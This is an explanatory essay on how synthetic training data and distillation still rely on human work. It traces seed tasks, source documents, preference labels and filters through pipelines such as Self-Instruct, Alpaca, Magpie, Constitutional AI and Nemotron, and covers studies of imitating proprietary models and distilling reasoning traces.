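# How far synthetic training data and distillation still depend on human data

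## What is synthetic training data, and where does human work enter it?

Synthetic training data is training material produced by an AI model or by an automated pipeline built around one. It can be a rewritten encyclopedia article, a mathematics problem with its solution, a made-up conversation between a user and an assistant, or a judgement about which of two answers is better. Developers use it where human data is scarce or expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one preference judgement at around a dollar or more from a human and under a cent from a model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft language model trained mostly on synthetic data.

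The models that generate synthetic data learned from human writing, and people often supply the examples, documents or answer keys that a pipeline uses.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of a word or part of one. Its first and longest stage of training, pretraining, runs over a very large collection of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity to minimise is

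−Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model has predicted the text well. Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Webscale-RL*, call this imitation learning. What the model imitates is mostly human: web pages, Wikipedia, books and code, usually more than a trillion tokens in all, with some text from other models mixed in.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a document plausibly but is poor at following instructions. Developers improve this in post-training. They train the model further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from people who compare pairs of answers, or from software that checks the result of a calculation or a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by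 more than 100 experts, describes post-training as highly labour-intensive and credits synthetic data with making it less so. When one model produces training data for another, the first is called the teacher and the second the student.

### Distillation in its original form

Distillation is the best-known way to train a student model from a teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) presented it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* as a way to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a small one that takes less computation to run. They worked with classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. An ordinary training label for a photograph names only the right class, while a trained classifier gives a probability for every class. In their example, a good classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will do so far more often than it mistakes the BMW for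 a carrot. The relative probabilities of the wrong answers carry information about how the teacher generalises, and a student can learn from them.

The trouble is that these probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues' remedy was to soften them. A classifier first computes a score zᵢ for each class, and then converts the scores to probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

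T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. Suppose the teacher gives the photograph scores of 10, 4 and 0:

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| Probability at T = 5 | 0.696 | 0.210 | 0.094 |

The student computes its own probabilities at the same raised temperature, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's pᵢ and the student's qᵢ:

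L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

If one student has exactly the teacher's scores and another has the truck and carrot scores swapped (10, 0, 4), both give BMW a probability of 0.9975, so the bare label "BMW" cannot distinguish them. At T = 5, the softened loss is 0.80 for the student that matches the teacher, the lowest value possible, and 0.89 for the other. Where correct labels exist, Hinton and colleagues add an ordinary loss on those labels at T = 1, with a smaller weight. They multiply the softened loss by T² because the adjustments it produces shrink as 1/T². After training, the student runs at T = 1.

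Hinton and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits gives an idea of how much information from human labels a student network can get through its teacher. The teacher, a large network trained on 60,000 labelled images, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained without the teacher, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's softened outputs. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they raised its bias for that class. They chose the size of the increase using the test set, so 14 is a best case. Even so, information from the human labels for threes had reached the student through the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

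### The same word for a different operation

A language model is in effect a classifier over its vocabulary, applied afresh at each position, so the method carries over. In the version closest to the original, as Lambert sets it out, the student matches the teacher's whole distribution at every token. That takes access to the teacher's probabilities, and often a shared tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Lambert also describes a shortcut that Kim and Rush introduced in 2016. The teacher writes out one high-probability answer û, and the student learns to predict it:

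−Σⱼ log p(ûⱼ | prompt, û₁, …, ûⱼ₋₁)

This is the pretraining loss again, with a teacher's text where the human text used to be.

Customers of a commercial model receive text without the full probabilities behind it, so they can use only the shortcut. In the BMW example, answers sampled from the teacher at T = 1 would include "garbage truck" about once in 400 answers and "carrot" about once in 22,000, whereas the softened outputs show both in a single example. Long answers make up for some of the missing information because a written-out solution shows each step of a method.

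The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through such services, and that "synthetic data" is a better name for what developers do instead. But usage has favored "distillation," which in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) covers any training of a less capable model on a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic used the term to accuse three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. "Imitation" is a clearer name for cases like these, where the teacher belongs to someone else and the student's developer has only the teacher's text.

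### Five points of entry

Human work can enter a synthetic dataset in five ways: through the text the teacher model was pretrained on, the demonstrations and preference labels used to train it afterwards, the seeds that generation starts from, the source documents that the pipeline rewrites, and the questions, answers and tests used to filter the output. A single generated example can draw on all five. Cen and colleagues built a pipeline that turns web documents into questions and answers for reinforcement learning, and ran it on about a million documents to get 1.2 million pairs. As an invented example, a nurse's web page might say that an opened vial of insulin can be kept at room temperature for up to 28 days. The pipeline would turn this into the question "For how many days can a patient keep an opened vial of insulin at room temperature?" and the answer "28".

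GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that writes the questions, had learned English and some medicine from its **pretraining text** before it processed the page. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that text people wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent across the industry.

With pretraining alone, the model might have continued the nurse's page. It returned a question and a short answer because post-training had used **demonstrations and preference labels** to teach it to follow instructions. Lambert recalls that people were at first the only source of good ones. Models now write most of the demonstrations, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some human input remains even where a model does the labelling. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model revises and compares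 answers according to a list of principles that people wrote.

A **seed** is a human-written item from which a pipeline generates something new. Cen and colleagues' pipeline classifies the nurse's page as healthcare, assigns it an imagined reader, here a patient, and draws sample questions for that field from a curated library. The samples show the model what somebody decided a good question looks like, but they do not contain the 28 days. Seeds can contribute more than this. Self-Instruct grew a large set of instructions from a small stock of human-written tasks. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a snippet of code prompts a model to write a programming task, an explanation, a solution and candidate tests. The task has to make sense without the snippet, so the snippet's influence is hard to spot in the finished exercise.

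The insulin answer, by contrast, has to come from the source document. Cen and colleagues count this as an advantage because the generator doesn't need to solve the problem itself, so a cheaper model will do. Their pipeline depends less on a strong teacher model and more on what the nurse knew. Rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a whole page in another form, relies on its sources in the same way. Errors in the source also carry over, so if the nurse had typed 82 instead of 28, the answer would be 82. Abdin and colleagues found that even minor mistakes in the natural text they used could severely degrade the resulting synthetic documents.

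The **filter** would probably not catch the slip, because GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, checks that the page supports the answer and that the question does not give the answer away. The nurse's text is therefore the standard of correctness. It remains the standard during training, when the student earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches "28" and 0 otherwise. Other filters rely less on human material. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents a framework for producing synthetic data, lists format checks, programs that validate code, comparisons with source documents and model judges. A format check needs no human answer to the question at hand. Abdin and colleagues used another procedure that needed no human answers. They generated several answers to each question, discarded the questions where the answers all agreed or were entirely inconsistent, and took the most common answer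 as correct for the rest. The questions themselves, though, came from websites and forums.

### What counts as synthetic

The insulin pair is synthetic by any definition, but other cases are less settled. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) observe that much of the literature uses "synthetic" to mean roughly text that a model wrote. They use the term more broadly for any supervision from an automated procedure, including preferences, rewards and feedback from a verifier. A verifier is a procedure outside the model, such as a proof checker or a test suite, that decides whether an output is correct.

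For example, a model might make a hundred attempts at a competition problem that a mathematician set, and software might keep those that reach the official answer. Under the narrow definition, the attempts are synthetic, while the problem and its answer are human. Li and colleagues would also call the software's "correct" label synthetic, although it comes from a comparison with a number that a person worked out. The International AI Safety Report describes synthetic data as artificially generated information that mimics real-world data, a definition that fits a simulation better than a rephrased web page. Abdin and colleagues call human-generated or otherwise non-synthetic data "organic".

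All these definitions classify data by the step that produced it. More of a training run's data counts as synthetic under the broad definition than under the narrow one, but the information in that data comes from the same sources either way.

The insulin question-answer pair would not exist without the nurse's page, and GPT-4.1 could not have phrased it without the writing it had learned from. A token count would still put the question's human share at zero, because nobody typed it. The pipeline added a question and a reward, neither of which was on the page. Cen and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning on 150,000 of their pairs, and it averaged 52.1 across seven benchmarks, against 48.3 for the same model after further pretraining on the original documents. The two runs differed in training method as well as in data, so the gap does not isolate what the generated text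 contributed. A count of who typed the tokens does not measure dependence on human work, which is determined by how much of the student's ability would remain if the human contribution at each point of entry were missing.

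## What did people supply to pipelines that generate instructions and labels?

Until about 2022, people wrote nearly all the demonstrations used to turn a base model into an assistant. Researchers then found that a model could produce most of them from a small set of human-written tasks. Around the same time, researchers also began using models to judge which of two answers is better.

### Self-Instruct

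The pipeline that set the pattern started from 175 tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wrote them with their labmates at the University of Washington, each as one instruction with one worked example. Their teacher was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a version that had been through pretraining only. The same model then served as the student. The pipeline runs in a loop:

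1. It draws eight instructions from the pool of tasks, six of them human-written and two from earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, guided by 12 classification instructions and 19 others from the seeds.
3. GPT-3 writes examples for the instruction. It normally writes an input and then an output. For classification tasks it writes the label first, because otherwise it favoured one label: for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually produced grammatical sentences.
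4. A filter removes malformed examples and near-copies, and the surviving tasks join the pool.

Three quarters of the instructions in each prompt for new tasks are human-written, however large the pool grows. The 175 seed tasks can supply many different prompts, since there are about 37 billion ways to choose six of them.

The filter against copies uses ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. If two instructions have m and n words and their longest common sequence has L words, the usual balanced score is 2L/(m + n). Wang and colleagues kept a new instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already in the pool. For example, changing "teacher" to "doctor" in the invented instruction "Suggest three gifts for a retired teacher" keeps six of the seven words, so the new version scores 0.86 and the filter discards it. "What presents would suit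 a former schoolteacher?" asks for much the same thing as the original but scores 0.14, so it stays. The filter enforces variety in wording but does not check whether answers are right.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 per seed, with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, each with one example, and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task. Only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable, and 54% of the examples were sound in every part.

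Training on this flawed material still changed GPT-3 a great deal. Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of human-written tasks. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 by ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers. They compared it with GPT-3 trained on about 50,000 examples from each of two human-built collections, and with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations.

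| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretraining only | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's human-built tasks | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on the benchmark's own training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data and those tasks | 51.6 |

Before this training, GPT-3 tended to write irrelevant, repetitive text and often failed to stop at the end of an answer. A large part of the jump from 6.8 to 39.9 must therefore have come from learning to answer the request and then stop, rather than from new knowledge. The gain on this benchmark levelled off after a few hundred generated instructions. On a separate set of 252 everyday requests, where people judged the answers, it levelled off only after about 16,000.

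Since GPT-3 was fine-tuned on its own outputs, the facts in its answers had to come from the seed tasks or from its pretraining. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, with 60% from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a collection of linked web pages, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. The 175 seed tasks gave the model examples of the form to put this material in.

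Wang and colleagues also used a stronger teacher, a later InstructGPT model, to rewrite all the outputs while keeping their generated instructions and inputs. GPT-3 trained with the new outputs did 10% better in human evaluation. The seeds had not changed, but the answers now came from a model that had learned from people's demonstrations and preferences.

### Alpaca, traced backwards

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford used a stronger teacher from the start for *Alpaca*. They took the same 175 seeds, simplified the pipeline and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, or about a cent per example. They then trained Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on the data for three hours, using eight graphics processors. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

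The Alpaca dataset consists of text from one model, and its documentation mentions the 175 human-written tasks. The rest of the human contribution came earlier, and the evidence for it is uneven.

| Link in the chain | What people supplied | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds for Alpaca's examples | 175 tasks | Documented |
| Preference training of text-davinci-003 | Comparisons of model answers, number unpublished | Kind documented, amount unknown |
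| Likely scale of its human data, judging by InstructGPT | Demonstrations for 12,725 prompts and rankings for 33,207 | Inferred |
| Pretraining of text-davinci-003 | Text and code in unpublished proportions | Kind documented, amount unknown |
| Pretraining of LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion tokens, 82% of them from web crawls | Documented |

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that the teacher, text-davinci-003, was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, which scores answers and was itself trained on human graders' comparisons. Scale, a data-labelling company, helped provide those comparisons but gives no totals in the article.

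Figures are available only for InstructGPT, the earlier model family on which text-davinci-003 was based. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors. They first wrote seed prompts, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. They then wrote demonstrations for these prompts and for others that customers had submitted. For a larger set of prompts, they ranked four to nine model answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,207 rankings yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

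The demonstrations were short. The contractors' answers total about 620,000 tokens, including those set aside for validation, based on the average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report. The count of 12,725 overstates how much people wrote, because software sometimes built several training prompts from one instruction and its worked examples. Together with the rankings, this small body of writing had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples.

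These figures may not exactly describe Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike, who called the model largely equivalent to the InstructGPT models but not identical. OpenAI may have used more human data for it, or different data, so the figures give only a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude.

The pretraining data of the teacher, text-davinci-003, is harder to reconstruct. The model belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, which OpenAI's model documentation described as trained on a blend of text and code. OpenAI did not publish the proportions, and GPT-3's published mix can't be assumed to apply.

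*LLaMA* (2023) reports that 67% of the model's training data came from the Common Crawl web archive and 15% from C4, a cleaned version of the same archive, with the rest from code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the vocabulary of a model's tokenizer to estimate the mix of text the tokenizer was built on. For LLaMA, the method confirmed the stated languages but put books at 23.1%, where Meta, the model's developer, had reported 4.5%. The researchers suspect that Meta built the tokenizer on a different collection with more books, in which case both figures could be right.

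Alpaca depended on more human work than the seed count suggests. If InstructGPT is a fair guide, people had written or ranked answers to some 46,000 prompts before anyone at Stanford sent a request to the teacher. Lambert puts the Alpaca dataset at around 10 million tokens, about one for every 100,000 used to pretrain the student, LLaMA 7B. Much of what Alpaca needed for everyday requests was probably in LLaMA already, so its near-tie with the teacher is weak evidence of how much capability it gained from the generated examples.

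### Harder seeds, other seeds and no seeds

Both the 175 tasks and the filter were still in use in 2025. *REFINE-AF* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts from these tasks and trains open models to write better instructions with automated feedback. *SeRL* (2025), on reinforcement learning with limited data, keeps the filter's 0.7 threshold. It also drops questions on which the model's repeated answers agree too much or too little, much as Abdin and colleagues did for Phi-4.

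Evol-Instruct, published in 2023 by a team from Microsoft and Peking University, uses a model to make existing instructions harder. The model can add a constraint, ask for something more specific, require more reasoning steps, or invent a rarer task in the same field. "Suggest three gifts for a retired teacher" could become "Suggest three gifts for a retired teacher with arthritis, for under $40 in total, and explain which she could use with one hand." ChatGPT rewrote the instructions and judged whether each new version added anything to the old one. The rewriting started from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, so the 175 seed tasks were two generations of model output away from the training data and no longer appeared in the prompts.

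*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) takes its answers from web text and has a model write the instructions. The researchers first train a base model on human-written pairs in reverse order, so that it learns to predict an instruction from its answer. They then give it a web passage that follows a heading, and it writes an instruction that the passage would answer well. For a passage on pruning roses, it might write "How should I prune my roses in winter?" The resulting dataset could be mistaken for fully synthetic data, but the answers, which are the longer part of each example and the part the student learns to write, come from web pages.

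Magpie, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, uses no seeds. It relies on the fixed format of an assistant model's conversations, in which one marker precedes the user's request and another precedes the model's reply. Magpie gives the model only the first marker. Because the model was trained on many conversations in which a request comes next, it writes one. The pipeline then submits that request in the normal way and records the answer. Repeated sampling produces different requests, and the Magpie team collected about four million before selecting a few hundred thousand for training.

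It looks as if human input has disappeared here, but compare what the two methods sample from. If θ stands for the teacher's weights, Self-Instruct draws an instruction x from

p_θ(x | s₁, …, s₈)

where s₁ to s₈ are the tasks in the prompt. Magpie draws it from

p_θ(x | marker)

The marker carries no information about gifts or roses. The specifics of the request come from θ, with some randomness from sampling, and θ results from the teacher's pretraining and post-training. Magpie's main teachers were Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models, which Meta says were post-trained on publicly available instruction datasets and more than 10 million human-annotated examples. So Magpie did without the 175 human-written tasks by using a teacher whose training relied on far more human work.

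Wang and colleagues could not have taken this route in 2022. GPT-3 had no chat format with a user's turn to complete, so after a bare marker it would have continued with any likely text. The seeds made up for the teacher's lack of post-training, and a teacher that has been post-trained does not need them.

Nobody has to write anything new for a Magpie dataset, so the method saves labour, and the same teacher model can produce such data indefinitely. But the method cannot supply the first aligned teacher. It also has no obvious source of requests outside the range that the teacher has learned to predict from users.

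A more recent dataset shows how little a prompt now needs to contain. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one short description of an imagined expert at a time, such as a specialist in medicine or law, and had it write a demanding question for that person. The descriptions came from PersonaHub, a collection that models had derived from web text. GPT-4o wrote several answers to each question, and a reward model picked the best. The 30,000 resulting examples turned the base version of Llama 3 8B into an assistant that beat Meta's own on two benchmarks:

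| Training data for Llama 3 8B | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct method | 100,000 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| WildChat (real users' chats with ChatGPT) | 652,000 | 14.8 | 11.7 |
| Magpie-Pro | 300,000 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| Meta's official post-training | over 10 million | 28.4 | 24.5 |
| PiKa | 30,000 | 32.8 | 33.5 |

The percentages show how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to that of a GPT-4 model, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval 2. Two problems make it hard to conclude from the table that synthetic requests are better than real ones. First, the judge was usually GPT-4o, which also wrote PiKa's answers, and Lambert cites research in which models favoured their own responses. PiKa kept its lead when GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini judged, but these come from the same company and may favour similar answers. Second, the WildChat answers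 also came from ChatGPT, in many cases from older versions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the questions' source from that of the teacher's quality.

Yin and colleagues also tested what the descriptions of experts contributed, using subsets of 10,000 examples. Without the descriptions, the average difficulty of the questions fell from 7.4 to 3.1 on a ten-point scale, and the length-corrected score dropped from 31.0% to 13.8%. Most of the drop in score seems to be due to the questions being easier. A subset that used the descriptions but kept only easy questions scored 21.9%, and without the length correction it did no better than the subset made without descriptions. A description of an imaginary cardiologist contains hardly any cardiology, but it steers GPT-4o towards a part of its training that a plain request for questions seldom reaches.

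### Who decides which answer is better?

Preference data went through a similar change, though people have kept a larger part in it. In InstructGPT's training, each comparison consists of a prompt x, the answer y₁ that the labeller preferred and the answer y₂ that the labeller did not. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

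The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training pushes the scores towards the labeller's order. The formula is the same whoever the labeller was. In AI feedback, the procedure is also the same, but a model chooses the preferred answer, y₁.

OpenAI's researchers also gave the human labellers detailed written instructions, so the labels did not reflect only the labellers' own taste. While collecting training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the values in annotated data often come from managers and clients rather than from the annotators. Giving the instructions directly to a model was a small further change.

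Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, uses a list of principles in two ways, according to Lambert. In the first, a model answers a prompt, then repeatedly receives a principle from the list and revises its latest answer to fit. The prompt and the final revision become a training example. In the second, a model receives a prompt, two answers labeled A and B, and principles from the list, and picks the better answer. Early versions compared the probabilities the model gave the tokens "A" and "B". These choices then train a reward model, just as human comparisons would.

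A model can therefore use a page of principles to produce any number of labels, but it also relies on earlier human data. To apply a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer", it needs a working idea of harm, which it got from human text and earlier human feedback. In Anthropic's original experiment, the AI feedback covered only harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness. The reward model learned from about 183,000 comparisons made by a model and about 135,000 made by people.

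UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, extended AI feedback to the general quality of answers. Its developers gathered around 64,000 prompts, had several models answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. People wrote the scoring guidelines but didn't need to read the answers. The scores still depended indirectly on human preference data, because OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-4. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the spread of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

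Model labels differ from human labels in their errors as well as their price. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preferences have low noise and high bias. For example, InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Combining labels from several people reduces this noise. If three labellers are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Asking a model three times helps much less if it has a consistent bias, such as favouring long answers, because it will make the same mistake each time. A student model trained on those labels then learns the bias too.

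### What 20,000 human examples did for Nemotron-4 340B

In its 2024 technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, Nvidia stated that over 98% of the data used to align the model was synthetic. People had annotated only about 20,000 examples. If these made up less than 2% of the data, the total was more than a million examples.

Half of the human data, about 10,000 examples, served as demonstrations. The other 10,000 were Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, for which annotators rated pairs of answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to judge many examples that no annotator saw. The model scored generated conversations so that the pipeline could drop the weak ones, and it chose between candidate answers for Nvidia's synthetic preference data.

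Nvidia's tests give some idea of how much the ratings helped. The company had first prompted a general language model to act as the judge. On difficult pairs where the better answer was already known, that judge was right 54% of the time, barely above guessing, while the reward model was right 87% of the time. The two judges were different models with different training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the 10,000 annotated examples. But the result suggests that Nvidia could not have replaced those examples by prompting a model of that period to judge carefully.

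The other 98% also had human sources. Mixtral, an instruction-trained model from Mistral, generated many of the prompts and the first round of answers. Other prompts came from a public collection of real users' chats. For mathematics, the pipeline could check generated answers against the answer keys of existing human-made problem sets. The 98% figure also excludes the 9 trillion tokens used to pretrain the model before alignment.

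### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

These early systems are now mainly of historical interest. Lambert dates the change to GPT-4 and other models of its time, the first that could reliably write and judge training data at scale. Within a year or two, models were better than most people at writing training answers. The datasets grew accordingly, from Alpaca's 10 million tokens to about 500 million in Tülu 3, an open post-training dataset from 2024, and around 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of worked reasoning.

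Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data in November 2025, has one of the best-documented recent training recipes. Its reasoning demonstrations come mostly from other developers' open models, and its prompts include questions from real users' chats. For preference data, it uses a method called delta learning. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion weights, answer the same prompt, and the pipeline labels the larger model's answer as better without a person or model comparing the two. This labeling relies on the developers' expectation that the larger model will usually do better, which is based on earlier human judgments and benchmarks.

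Lambert reports that Nvidia's recent models, including Nemotron 3 Nano, still use a mix of human preference data from Scale and feedback from language models, in a line of work that grew out of HelpSteer. He also describes research in which the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and leaving most to a model. People may label only a small share of such a dataset, but they mainly label the cases where the model's judgement is least reliable.

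Some of the human work has moved from judging answers to setting the standard for them. For tasks that software cannot check, developers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. In an example that Lambert reproduces, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, with a description of its significance, and rewards clear and engaging writing. Typically, one model writes the rubric and another applies it. But one template for science questions gives the rubric-writing model a reference answer with the key facts, and the rubric can be no more accurate than that answer. Lambert expects people to remain necessary for establishing what counts as correct and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

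## Does imitating a proprietary model transfer its capability?

Several results in early 2023 seemed to show that anyone could build a model nearly as good as a proprietary one by training on its outputs. Alpaca nearly tied with its teacher, and the developers of Vicuna, another student built on LLaMA, reported that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If such results held up, a company could spend heavily on a model and lose its advantage as soon as customers could query it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this idea by training imitations of ChatGPT.

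### What the 2023 imitations learned

The Berkeley researchers collected most of their data without querying ChatGPT, because its users had already posted many of its answers online. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site for sharing chats, about 27,000 answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

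About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The benchmarks gave a very different picture. Gudibande and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, coding with HumanEval, and factual recall with Natural Questions, which asks for things like the singer of a song. Training on the broad mix of conversations improved none of these scores, and adding more conversations didn't help. A larger base model did. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the broad mix made the students worse:

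| Student | Before imitation | After broad conversations | After questions like the benchmark's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The crowd workers had largely been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, about how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model reproduced ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. A rater with no expertise and little time would have had no reason to mark the answer down.

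Gudibande and colleagues suspected that scores fell partly because conversational training data is a poor match for benchmarks that expect short answers. They also agreed with a view they credit to John Schulman, then at OpenAI, that fine-tuning mainly trains a model to draw on information it already contains. If ChatGPT can name the singer of an obscure song but the student model never learned who sang it, training the student to give that name may teach it to confidently name a plausible singer whenever someone asks about a song.

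The best scores in the table come from a narrower experiment. Starting from ten Natural Questions examples, ChatGPT generated 6,000 more questions with short answers. Training LLaMA 13B on them closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Some of the gain probably came from practice in answering in a few words, since the benchmark counts only exact matches. Even so, imitating ChatGPT on one kind of task was much easier than imitating it broadly.

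Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what imitation can achieve. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of a pretraining dataset, and they thought it unreasonable to expect so little text to make up for everything ChatGPT had learned from the web and LLaMA had not. However, they tested only fairly small student models and only the simplest method, training on the teacher's finished answers. They noted that a developer could also use the teacher to give feedback during reinforcement learning, or choose the questions more cleverly.

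### Reasoning traces

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. In this working, called a reasoning trace, the model may try an approach, check it and start again. A student model trained on reasoning traces learns from the steps the teacher model took to reach its answer. ChatGPT's polished replies in 2023 mostly left those steps out.

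The Chinese company DeepSeek ran one of the clearest tests of what training on a teacher model's text adds. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used their reasoning model of that name to generate 800,000 examples. They then trained six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the examples, without any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it was not imitating another company's model, but the students still had only the teacher's text to learn from, as they would in imitation.

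| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B trained on R1's text | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's text | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's text | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The smallest student, which is about the size of the GPT-2 model used in the Berkeley study, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. But it did far worse than GPT-4o on the science questions, which require a lot of stored knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. This fits the 2023 finding that imitation does little to supply missing facts.

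Guo and colleagues also tested whether the student model needed a teacher. They trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. It scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They ran Gemini on 59,029 questions and kept 1,000 of the results, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised Qwen's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers extended the model's reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Gemini scored 60.0%.

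In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples, and its AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two teams measured different starting scores, probably because they sampled the model's answers differently. The test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

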